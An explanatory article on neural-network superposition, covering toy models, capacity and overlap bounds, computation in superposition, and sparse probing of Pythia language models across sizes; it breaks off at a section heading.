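# How superposition in language models changes with model width and scale

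## What superposition is and how model size could change it

Superposition occurs when a neural network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French" or "this token ends a sentence". Superposition matters to researchers who study how language models work internally because it makes their most direct method inadequate. That method is to go through the neurons one at a time and write down what each represents, but a list with one entry per neuron will miss some features if the layer has more features than neurons.

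Superposition could become more or less severe as models grow. A wider layer has more dimensions, which could leave more room for each feature. But a larger model also learns more features, such as those for rarer words, obscure facts, and distinctions that a small model doesn't make. These new features could take up all the added room or need more than was added.

### Residual stream, MLP layers and neurons

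Most large language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers at each token's position. This vector is called the residual stream, and its number of entries is the model width. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

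There are two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. They hold about two thirds of the parameters, and Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, credit them with most of the work of extracting features. An MLP layer multiplies the stream vector h by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function σ to each entry on its own, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to bring it back to the model width:

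a = σ(W_in h + b_in), output = W_out a + b_out

Each entry of a is the activation of one neuron. The MLP width is the number of neurons in one MLP layer, often about four times the model width. In the gated MLPs that many recent models use, a neuron's activation is the product of two values computed from the residual stream, but "neuron" still means one hidden unit, measured after the nonlinearity.

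### Why features may line up with neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions. If features 1 and 2 are active with strengths x₁ and x₂, the layer's activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the features' directions. A neuron is one of many possible directions and lies along a single axis.

The individual axes of the residual stream have no built-in meaning. If someone applied the same rotation to every vector in the stream and undid it in all the weights that read from the stream, the model would produce the same text, but each entry would hold a different mixture. There is therefore no reason to expect a single entry to mean anything by itself, although training algorithms can slightly favour some axes as a side effect. The axes do matter inside an MLP layer, because the nonlinearity σ acts on each entry separately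 and rotating its input changes what comes out. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. Two features that share a neuron pass through the same nonlinearity and can disturb each other, which somewhat favours keeping them apart during training but doesn't guarantee it.

Researchers can therefore meaningfully look for features with their own neuron in an MLP layer, but in the residual stream they can only study directions and how much those directions overlap.

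A dedicated, or monosemantic, neuron responds to only one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Gurnee and colleagues found apparent examples of both in the Pythia family of open models. One neuron activated on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Another, in an early layer of the smallest model, activated on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated phrases.

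Proving that a neuron is dedicated to one concept is much harder than finding a second thing it responds to. One French neuron also fired on French names in English text, and any neuron might respond to something so rare that no sample contains it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that whether a neuron counts as dedicated can also depend on what one considers a single concept.

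The term "feature" has the same problem. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which would include arbitrary mixtures like "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which may exclude real discoveries by the model. The third, which they preferred, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably give a neuron. They concede that this definition is slightly circular. The circularity is a bigger problem when studying scale, because adopting the definition means assuming that features get their own neurons once the model is big enough. Defining a feature as a property that the model represents, whatever the model's size, leaves open whether larger models give features their own neurons.

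### How a layer can hold more features than dimensions

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. If the angles may differ slightly from 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n. But an active feature then causes errors in the reading of other features whose directions overlap with its own, which is called interference.

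Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two on-or-off features in a single dimension. The network adds 1 when feature A is present and subtracts 1 when feature B is present. The reading for A is the value itself if it is positive and zero otherwise. The reading for B applies the same rule after flipping the sign. Both readings are right unless A and B occur together, when the value is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as when neither is present. If each feature is independently present in one of every hundred inputs, they occur together in only one of every ten thousand, so each reading recovers about 99% of its feature's variance.

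A linear reading, which can't discard negative values, never recovers more than half of the variance in this example, however rare the features are. Shi and colleagues therefore count a set of features as being in superposition only if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still read each of them to a stated accuracy. They likewise count only readable features when calculating features per dimension, which is the number of represented features divided by the number of neurons or dimensions that hold them. In this example, the nonlinear reading gives two features per dimension, while no feature meets any reasonably strict accuracy standard with the linear reading.

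### Polysemantic neurons are not enough

Superposition is only one of several possible causes of polysemantic neurons, though people often take these neurons as proof of it. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents two features, one on each neuron. Rotating both features' directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The layer still has as many dimensions as features, and the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other. Shi and colleagues review work in which random starting weights put several features on the same neuron and training left them there, even though the networks had more neurons than they needed.

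The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds an example from arithmetic. A small network can multiply x by y by approximating (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracting the second from the first. A researcher who tests its neurons one at a time will find some that fire when either x or y is large, and may call them polysemantic, even though the problem has only two dimensions and the network has no excess of features. The essay concludes that superposition probably does cause a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity researchers observe, but it gives no concrete demonstration of the alternatives in real models.

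If a layer responds to many more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. Gurnee and colleagues give an imaginary example with 100 neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The layer represents 200 features, each on exactly one neuron, and no neuron is dedicated to a single feature. Because a text is rarely both Python code and a romance novel, the model can use information from earlier layers to determine which of the two features an active neuron represents.

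Superposition is thus a claim about a whole layer, and establishing it requires counting the layer's features. Nobody has a complete count for a real language model. Gurnee and colleagues offer a plausibility argument instead. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, has about 5 million neurons and probably contains information about more people than that, in addition to everything else it has learned. This argument seems convincing for the model as a whole, but it doesn't show how many features any one layer holds.

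Several papers from 2026 make it less certain how much superposition MLP layers contain. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the dictionaries researchers train to replace them. Tigges and colleagues report that most neurons in the model they studied have one job, or one that far outweighs the rest. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. If most neurons have one job, an MLP layer can average many features per neuron only if the remaining neurons carry a great many, or if an apparent single job contains several finer features. These findings don't rule out dense packing in the residual stream, which has fewer dimensions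 than an MLP layer has neurons.

### Three questions about scale

"Does superposition grow with scale?" runs together three questions:

- What share of features have a dedicated neuron?
- How many features are there per dimension?
- How much do any two features interfere?

A wider layer can give more features their own neurons and still pack the remaining features more tightly. In an invented example, a layer grows from 10 neurons to 20, while the features it represents grow from 30 to 100. In the small layer, 2 features have dedicated neurons and the other 28 share 8 neurons, or 3.5 features per neuron. In the large layer, 8 features have dedicated neurons and the other 92 share 12 neurons, or about 7.7 features per neuron.

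| | Small layer | Large layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10 | 20 |
| Features | 30 | 100 |
| Features with a dedicated neuron | 2 (7%) | 8 (8%) |
| Features per neuron | 3 | 5 |
| Typical overlap of two sharing features | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The last row of the table uses a lower bound that Shi and colleagues review. For d directions of length one in m dimensions, the squared overlaps between all ordered pairs of distinct directions total at least d(d − m)/m. Dividing by the number of pairs, d(d − 1), and taking the square root gives a typical overlap, where 0 means right angles and 1 means the same direction. The table assumes that, in both layers, the features that share dimensions overlap as little as this bound allows.

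So the large layer has four times as many dedicated neurons, more features per neuron, and slightly less overlap between any two features that share neurons. Superposition would seem to decrease with size if we counted only dedicated neurons, but to increase if we counted features per neuron.

The squared overlaps of one sharing feature with all the others add up to 2.5 in the small layer and 6.7 in the large layer, because the large layer has many more sharing features. Each pair overlaps less on average in the large layer, however, so the change in interference depends on how many features are active at once. Interference falls if a typical token activates the same number of features in both layers, but rises if the number of active features grows along with the total number of features.

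The choice of features to test can also distort the answer. Suppose the most common features get dedicated neurons first, and a researcher tests only the ten most common. The researcher might find that 20% of them have dedicated neurons in the small layer and 80% in the large one, while the share among all features rises only from 7% to 8%. Real studies often face this problem because people mostly think to test common features.

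### Width, depth and data change together

The invented layer changed only in width, but developers usually make larger models both wider and deeper, and often train them on more text or a different mixture of text. Design changes can matter too. Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that almost no neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1 were interpretable at first, and that 99–100% became so after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in model size or training data. Someone comparing two models from different generations could easily mistake an effect like that for an effect of scale.

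Pythia is a better test bed than most. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters with a consistent design, each on about 300 billion tokens in the same order. The seven sizes that Gurnee and colleagues probed have these dimensions:

| Model | Layers | Model width | MLP width | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 2,048 | 12,288 |
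| 160M | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 131,072 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 196,608 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 10,240 | 327,680 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 524,288 |

The largest of these models has about 43 times as many neurons as the smallest. It is 8 times as wide, with 16,384 neurons per layer instead of 2,048, and about 5.3 times as deep, with 32 layers instead of 6. Only the added width gives each layer more room for features. Extra depth could still reduce crowding by spreading the same features over more layers, or increase it by letting the model compute features that a shallower one can't.

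Training every model on the same text removes one confounder but leaves a milder one, because smaller models get far more training relative to their size. The 70M model was trained on more than 4,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 43 for the 6.9B model.

A few pairs of models in the table nearly isolate width or depth. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers, but the larger is twice as wide. The 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 32 layers, with widths of 2,560 and 4,096. The 1B and 1.4B models are both 2,048 wide, but have 16 and 24 layers. Learning rates also differ within each pair, so no pair isolates width or depth completely. Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models represent features with fewer neurons on average, but they drew that trend from the whole range of sizes, where width and depth mostly increase together.

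## What toy models predict when width increases

Theorists train small networks on artificial data whose features they choose, so they know exactly which features the network has to represent. In these toy models, increasing the width usually gives more features their own dimension. The remaining features can become more or less crowded, depending on how many other features the data contains and how rare they are.

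### Squeezing features through a narrow layer

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress a list of n feature values into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild the list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of feature values and h is the compressed vector, whose length m represents model width. Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and b holds one adjustable offset, or bias, per feature. Each feature value is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error in the rebuilt values, with each feature's error weighted by its importance I_i. In a language model, importance would correspond to how much a feature improves predictions.

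For inputs with a single feature active at full strength, the loss has two parts:

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(|W_i|² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_i·W_j + b_j)²

The first part of the loss shrinks as the network represents more features. The second part is interference, which occurs when an active feature i makes the reading for feature j wrongly positive. The ReLU removes the error from negative overlaps between feature directions, and a slightly negative bias also removes it from small positive ones. Without the ReLU, every overlap increases the loss, and the best network represents only the m most important features.

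"Toy Models of Superposition" reports an experiment in which a network had two dimensions to represent five features of decreasing importance. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and left out the rest. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

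Whether two features should share a dimension depends on their rarity and relative importance. In the earlier example of two on-or-off features in one dimension, suppose each feature is independently active with probability p, and the first has importance 1 and the second importance v. A network that ignores the second feature has an expected loss of pv, and one that ignores the first has an expected loss of p. If the network represents the features as opposite directions, it makes errors only when both are active, so its expected loss is p²(1 + v). Sharing therefore gives the lowest loss when v is between p/(1 − p) and (1 − p)/p. That range is 1/9 to 9 for features active 10% of the time and 1/99 to 99 for features active 1% of the time. At p = 0.5, no value of v favors sharing. Elhage and colleagues trained networks across a grid of sparsities and importances and found the same three outcomes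 (ignoring the first feature, ignoring the second, or sharing), with abrupt changes between them.

### Capacity

"Shared" covers a lot of cases, from two features in a dimension to fifty. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension feature i has to itself:

C_i = (W_i·W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

The sum in the denominator runs over all features, including i. If W_i is at right angles to every other direction, only the term for i is nonzero and the capacity is 1. Overlap with other directions increases the denominator and reduces the capacity. A feature with no direction has capacity 0 by convention.

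For two opposite vectors in one dimension, W_1 = 1 and W_2 = −1, each feature has capacity 1² / (1² + (−1)²) = 1/2. In a pentagon, which has five features in two dimensions, each feature has capacity 2/5. In both cases the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, since 2 × 1/2 = 1 and 5 × 2/5 = 2. In general, the capacities of all features in a layer with m dimensions add up to at most m. If they add up to exactly m, the average capacity of the represented features is m divided by their number, which is the reciprocal of features per dimension.

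Rotating all the feature directions together doesn't change a feature's capacity. A feature with a capacity of 1 therefore has a dimension to itself, which may or may not be a neuron.

### Which features gain when dimensions are added

At the optimum, a small increase in capacity must reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature whose capacity is strictly between 0 and 1. If giving feature A another hundredth of a dimension would reduce the loss by more than taking a hundredth from feature B would increase it, that transfer would improve the network, so the original split couldn't have been the best one. The reduction may be larger for a feature at capacity 1, because its capacity can't increase, and smaller for a feature at 0, because its capacity can't decrease.

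Features share dimensions only if returns to capacity diminish, meaning that the first tenth of a dimension helps a feature more than the last tenth. If returns increase instead, concentrating capacity is always better, so each feature gets either a whole dimension or none.

Scherlis and colleagues solve the problem exactly for a network that must compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ v_i x_i², with fewer squaring neurons than features. The weight v_i is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and they all have the same kurtosis k, which is the average of x_i⁴ and rises as features become rarer. For k above 3, the best capacity is

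C_i = (k − 1)/(k − 3) · v_i/λ − 2/(k − 3)

with negative values raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. The number λ is the importance a feature needs to earn a full dimension. It is as low as the budget allows, so it falls as the layer widens. Features below 2λ/(k − 1) get nothing. For k of 3 or less, no feature shares.

As an example, take features that are zero in four inputs out of five and otherwise equally likely to be plus or minus a fixed number. Their kurtosis is 5, and the formula reduces to C_i = 2v_i/λ − 1. With four features of importance 64, 48, 36 and 27, the best capacities are:

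| Dimensions | Importance 64 | Importance 48 | Importance 36 | Importance 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With one dimension, λ is about 75, so the third feature falls just short of the 37 it would need to be represented. Adding a second dimension lowers λ to 56, and the feature gets a small share of a dimension. A third dimension increases that share, and a fourth gives the feature a dimension of its own.

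Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition should disappear with enough scale, remain a constant fraction of features, or grow. The formula allows any of these outcomes when applied to longer lists of features, depending on how quickly importance falls off across the list.

- If the list above continued forever, with each feature three quarters as important as the one before, exactly two features would share at every width. A layer with 100 dimensions would have 99 dedicated features and two sharing ones.
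- If the i-th feature had importance 1/i instead, the number of sharing features would grow in step with the number of dedicated ones. At any large width, half of the represented features would have their own dimension, and the layer would hold about 1.4 features per dimension. For rarer features, with a kurtosis of 101, only one represented feature in fifty would be dedicated, and the layer would hold about 12.5 per dimension.
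- If features further down the list were also rarer, the range of importances that share would widen as the layer reached them. The dedicated share would then fall with width, even as the number of dedicated features rose.

Language probably has a long tail of rare features. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people who are mentioned less than once per million tokens.

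The rule that important features get dimensions first has exceptions. Scherlis and colleagues compared the two toy models with six features in three dimensions. The model from Elhage and colleagues sometimes kept a feature in superposition even though it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. That model also often forms small separate groups of features, such as opposite pairs, while the model from Scherlis and colleagues puts all features that share dimensions into one large group where they interfere with one another. Small groups would be easier to interpret, because a suitable choice of axes leaves each neuron with only a few features.

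Both calculations assume independent features, but features of text often occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that a network with room for only one of two correlated features represents their sum as a single feature and drops the difference. A wider layer could represent the two separately, so widening may split one broad feature into two narrower ones as well as add missing features.

### Overlap falls as 1/m however many features there are

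The lower bound on overlap used earlier for the invented layers depends only on the number of directions and dimensions. The dot products of n directions of length one in m dimensions form an n × n matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, and every other entry is the overlap of a pair. Because the directions lie in m dimensions, the matrix has at most m non-zero eigenvalues, which add up to the diagonal total, n. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. This sum is smallest when the m eigenvalues all equal n/m, so it is at least m(n/m)² = n²/m.

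Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves n²/m − n, or n(n − m)/m, for the n(n − 1) pairs. The average squared overlap is therefore at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

which is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. The largest overlap can't be smaller than the square root of this average, a result known as the Welch bound.

When features far outnumber dimensions, the smallest possible typical overlap between their directions barely depends on the number of features. In 4,096 dimensions, it is 0.0153 for 100,000 features and 0.0156 for a million. Directions drawn at random in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. A researcher who finds that squared overlaps fall as 1/m across model sizes can therefore conclude that the directions are spread out about as evenly as possible, but can't infer how many features each model represents.

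### From partial to full representation

In the toy model with identical features, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features learned, as long as features far outnumbered dimensions. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied what happens when no features are left to learn. They used the same network and made all features equally important. Their main case has n = 10,000 features, of which an average of E = 50 are active on each input, with strengths between 0 and 2.

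In narrow networks, the features split into two groups even though nothing in the data distinguished them. Some were represented by vectors of substantial length, while the rest had vectors of almost zero length. The represented group grew with network width until, at a critical width m*, it contained all 10,000 features. Loss fell slowly with width below m* and approximately as 1/m above it. The network represented more features than it had dimensions at every width tested. Features per dimension peaked near m*, because further widening spread the same features over more dimensions.

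The transition comes from a comparison of costs. Ignoring a feature costs the same at every width, because the network always misses it when it is active. Representing a feature costs interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks with width. Guo and colleagues model the interference on a feature as random noise whose variance is E times the average squared strength times the average squared overlap from the formula above. Negative biases filter out most of this noise on inactive features, at the price of weakening active ones. Balancing the two costs gives

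m* ~ E log(n/E)

up to a constant factor. For n = 10,000 and E = 50, the natural logarithm of 200 is 5.3, so E log(n/E) is about 265. The constant works out to 1 for the strengths they used, but the derivation assumes limits that a finite network only approximates, and it doesn't correctly capture how m* changes with the spread of strengths. So 265 is better read as a scale than as an exact threshold.

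Taking it at face value, their formulas give these figures at the transition and beyond:

| Width | Features per dimension | Typical overlap | Typical noise (average strength = 1) | Loss relative to ignoring every feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 265 | 38 | 0.061 | 0.49 | 1/2 |
| 530 | 19 | 0.042 | 0.35 | 1/4 |
| 1,060 | 9 | 0.029 | 0.24 | 1/8 |

The network represents every feature only once it reaches the critical width, where the loss from doing so is half the loss from representing none. Equal losses are not enough, because an extra feature also adds noise to all the others, which doubles the loss from including it.

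In the formula, the critical width depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many there are in total. If a larger data set had a million features but still only 50 active per input, each feature would be a hundred times rarer. The critical width would rise from about 265 to about 495, and the layer could hold about 2,000 features per dimension at that width instead of 38. If each feature stayed as common as before, 5,000 would be active at once, the critical width would be about 26,500, and the peak would remain at 38 features per dimension. Whether larger language models can pack their extra features densely therefore depends heavily on how many features a typical token activates.

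Guo and colleagues also studied features whose frequencies fall as a power of their rank. As width increased, the networks represented features roughly in order of frequency, and common features got more space. The critical width rose because the rarest features were represented only in wider networks. But they considered only moderate unevenness, with an exponent of 0.2 in several examples, whereas Shi and colleagues report an exponent near 1 for token frequencies in text. With frequencies that uneven, a model might not reach full representation at any practical width.

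Some evidence supports a critical width in language models. Sarkar and Deka, cited by Guo and colleagues, trained narrow models to imitate a larger language model. Below a width that scaled as E log(n/E), the models' loss reached a floor, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to discarded features.

### Neurons that share features by chance

The network considered so far represents features as directions in a compressed vector that has no neurons. Elhage and colleagues built a second toy model with a ReLU on each hidden unit. Its 40 neurons were used to compute the absolute values of 100 features, each a fifth less important than the one before. When features were active at least 30% of the time, every neuron represented a single feature. At 1%, the neurons for the most important features still tended to represent only one each, but a growing number of the others were highly polysemantic. At 0.1%,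 all the neurons were highly polysemantic. This matches the allocation theory, with neurons in place of dimensions.

Neurons can also share features by chance, because of their random starting weights. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that regularisation (a penalty used in training) or noise in the neurons can preserve this sharing.

A simple model of how collisions depend on width assigns each of n features to one of m neurons at random. The chance that a given feature shares its neuron with another is 1 − (1 − 1/m)^(n−1). This is about 63% with as many neurons as features, 10% with ten times as many, and 1% with a hundred times as many. The expected number of colliding pairs, n(n − 1)/2m, drops below one only when the number of neurons reaches about half the square of the number of features. If the ratio of neurons to features is fixed, the share of features that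 collide stays about the same as both numbers grow. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, likewise reports that a constant fraction of features can collide even when neurons outnumber them.

Real training doesn't assign features to neurons quite this randomly, so these percentages are only a guide. They still imply that polysemantic neurons could persist in a layer wide enough not to need them, and that they could become rarer with width even if the layer needs to hold the same number of features per dimension.

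### Computing takes more room than storing

So far the networks have mostly had to preserve features, but MLP layers also compute new ones, such as "this text is French and about law" from "French" and "about law". *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how to compute the AND of every pair among n on-or-off features when only a few are active at once. The obvious solution uses a separate neuron for each pair, or n(n − 1)/2 neurons in total, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise.

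Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a bias of −1, so that the neuron is active when at least two features in its subset are. Averaging the neurons connected to both features 3 and 8 gives the AND of those features. If features 3 and 20 are active instead, a few of those neurons will also be connected to feature 20 and activate by mistake, but most won't, so the average stays near zero. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), the number of active inputs must be far below the number of neurons for the same weights to serve unrelated calculations.

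If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons this construction needs grows roughly as the square root of n, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for the permitted error. For deep networks, Hänni and colleagues add layers that correct accumulated errors. A network of width m can then emulate a sparse logical circuit of width about m^1.5 on almost all admissible inputs. A linear readout recovers every AND in such a network, even though no neuron is dedicated to one.

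These results describe behaviour at very large sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that the logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features in the version where each input has its own dimension. The results also don't show that training would find the construction. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer makes all the ANDs readable even with random weights, so finding a feature in a layer's activations doesn't prove that the model learned or uses it.

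In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), Adler and Shavit prove an upper limit on how many features a network can compute. If a network design must be able to output q ANDs in any specified order, there are q! possible orders, so the parameters must hold about q log q bits to select one. A layer that connects m neurons to m others has m² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the number of layers is fixed, the network can compute at most about m²/log m features. A layer of the same width can store exponentially many, provided that few are active at once.

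The limit applies to a design that must handle every possible order. A single fixed task can need fewer neurons, so the square-root construction of Hänni and colleagues doesn't contradict the limit. With one bit per weight and a single layer, the limit allows 4,096 neurons to compute about 850,000 features, or 200 per neuron, and 8,192 neurons to compute about 380 per neuron. The maximum number of computed features per neuron therefore rises almost in proportion to width.

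The training loss can affect how many features a toy network handles. Shi and colleagues review an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Trained on squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. Trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Language models normally train on neither loss, so the experiment doesn't settle which solution they learn.

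### Predictions for real models

The theory's predictions depend on whether the number of features is fixed, so that a wide enough model could represent them all, or whether there is a long tail of increasingly rare features.

| As width grows | Fixed number of features | Long tail of rare features |
|---|---|---|
| Space for a given important feature | Grows towards a whole dimension | Grows towards a whole dimension |
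| Share of represented features with their own dimension | Eventually rises to 100% | Can stay constant or fall |
| Features per dimension | Peak near the critical width, then fall | Can stay constant or keep rising |
| Average squared overlap | About 1/m, until width approaches the number of features | About 1/m |
| Loss | Falls as 1/m above the critical width | Depends on how much the ignored features matter |
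| Sharing by chance | Becomes rarer | Stays common if features grow in step with neurons |

The first and fourth rows are the most robust predictions but the least informative about superposition as a whole, because they are nearly the same in both worlds. The 1/m fall in loss is less robust. Guo and colleagues derive it for a network that represents every feature, and in work by Liu and colleagues, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, the exponent changed when feature frequencies fell steeply enough.

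The predictions in the second and third rows differ between the two worlds, but common features can't be used to test them, because common features should become less crowded with width in either world. A test would need rare features that the large models represent and the small ones don't.

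## Sparse probing of Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters

In a real language model, unlike a toy model, researchers have to guess which features exist and then look for them. Gurnee and colleagues searched seven Pythia models for more than 100 properties of text, such as "this code is written in Go" or "this person is a politician". They wanted to know how few neurons they needed to detect each one.

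On average, probes needed fewer neurons to detect a feature in larger models. But the trend differs a lot between kinds of feature, and the number of neurons needed can fall for reasons other than less superposition.

### How the probes work

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model unchanged. If a is the vector of neuron activations in one MLP layer, a linear probe computes w·a + b and predicts that a feature is present when the result is positive. A sparse probe uses at most k neurons, so the other entries of w are zero. With k = 1, the probe is a threshold on one neuron.

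Gurnee and colleagues searched for the best k neurons with a method they call adaptive thresholding, because trying every combination is impractical. A layer of the 6.9B model has 16,384 neurons, and there are more than 700 billion ways to choose three of them. For each feature and layer, they first kept the 1,024 neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the feature. They then trained a probe on many of these neurons, kept the ones with the largest weights, retrained on those alone, and repeated this as k fell from 256 to 1.

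They scored each probe on held-out examples with F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a French probe fires on 90 of 100 French passages and on 30 of 800 passages in other languages. Its precision is 90/120 = 0.75, its recall is 0.9, and its F1 is 0.82. Gurnee and colleagues took each feature's F1 at its best layer, then averaged these scores across each collection of features.

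The features came in ten collections. Some features describe a single token, such as its part of speech. Others describe a whole passage, such as its language, and for these the probe received each neuron's average activation over the passage. A neuron for French nouns could score well on these averages without firing throughout a French text, so Gurnee and colleagues checked individual tokens before describing a neuron as a French neuron.

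### Only some kinds of feature became sparser

The trends they report for five of the collections are quite different:

| Collection | Features | Share of examples with the feature | F1 of always answering "yes" | In larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming languages | 9 | 11% | 0.20 | Fewer neurons needed |
| Facts about people | 17 | 17–50% | 0.29–0.67 | Fewer neurons needed |
| Parts of speech | 16 | 20% | 0.33 | Little change |
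| Compound words | 21 | 20% | 0.33 | Little change |
| Plain-text properties | 11 | 26% | 0.41 | More neurons needed for some of the simplest |

The facts about people include occupation, gender, political party and whether the person is alive. Plain-text properties include capital letters, digits and leading spaces. The fourth column can be calculated from the third, and shows why a raw F1 score is hard to interpret. A score of 0.6 would be good for detecting a programming language, but for gender it would be worse than always answering "yes".

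Averaged over all features and model sizes, the best single neuron scored about 0.83, and eight well-chosen neurons scored only slightly higher, at about 0.89. One random neuron scored 0.57, and eight random neurons scored 0.76. In a typical Pythia model, most of the tested features had a single neuron that predicted them fairly well, so scores had limited room to improve with size.

Individual features were more erratic than the averages. Some gained a good neuron only in the larger models, some lost one, and many stayed the same or changed without a clear pattern. With only one trained model per size, there is no way to tell how much of this would change with a different random start.

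The scale comparison has a random baseline, in which a probe reads k random directions in the layer instead of k chosen neurons. This corrects for how much any k measurements reveal about a feature, but not for the larger choice of neurons in larger models. Suppose that how well neurons match a feature follows the same normal distribution in every model. The best of the 12,288 neurons in the 70M model would then be about 3.9 standard deviations above average, and the best of the 524,288 in the 6.9B model about 4.7. The best neuron would therefore match the feature better in the larger model, even though the typical neuron was no more specialised.

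A fairer baseline would pick the best directions from a random set with as many directions as the layer has neurons. Gurnee and colleagues did this for compound words in four early layers of the 1B model, and the best neurons still beat the best random directions. This is good evidence that features align with neurons more than chance would predict. They didn't report the same comparison across model sizes.

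Because the larger models have wider layers, each fixed value of k covers a smaller share of the layer in them. A probe with 256 neurons reads an eighth of a layer in the 70M model but only 1/64 of one in the 6.9B model. The initial selection of 1,024 neurons also discards half of the layer in the smallest model and 15/16 of it in the largest. These differences shouldn't matter much at k = 1, but they could put the larger models at a disadvantage at high k.

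### A good probe doesn't need a dedicated neuron

The compound words show most clearly that a single neuron can score well without being dedicated to one feature. To find neurons for "social security", Gurnee and colleagues used 2,000 short passages ending in that phrase, 4,000 in which "social" came before a different word, and 4,000 in which "security" came after a different word. For each of the 21 compound words, they found many single neurons that separated the phrase from such alternatives almost perfectly. On a much wider sample of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

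The probe can't detect this because the target phrase is much more common in its test set than in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires on every occurrence of a phrase and on 1% of everything else. If 20% of the examples contain the phrase, as in the compound-word data, the neuron's precision is 96% and its F1 is 0.98. If the phrase accounts for one in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, only about one in a thousand of the neuron's activations is on the phrase.

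The model can still recover the phrase "social security" by combining neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all fired on the phrase but otherwise fired on mostly different things. The sum of the three activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed. They describe this as the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model.

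Phrases are well suited to this kind of sharing because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so two never interfere by being active at once. The sharing persisted in larger models, with neuron 0 of layer 1 responding to many unrelated phrases in all seven models. The flat scores for compound words are therefore compatible with heavy superposition at every size. Gurnee and colleagues also argue from the neurons' weights and biases that the first quarter of the layers contains the most superposition, which appears to conflict with findings in the OPT models.

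A similar problem arose with a neuron that scored above 0.95 at detecting the titles of scientific papers. Titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and most of the others were section headings. This neuron probably does respond to a single feature, but one broader than paper titles.

### Larger models may simply know more

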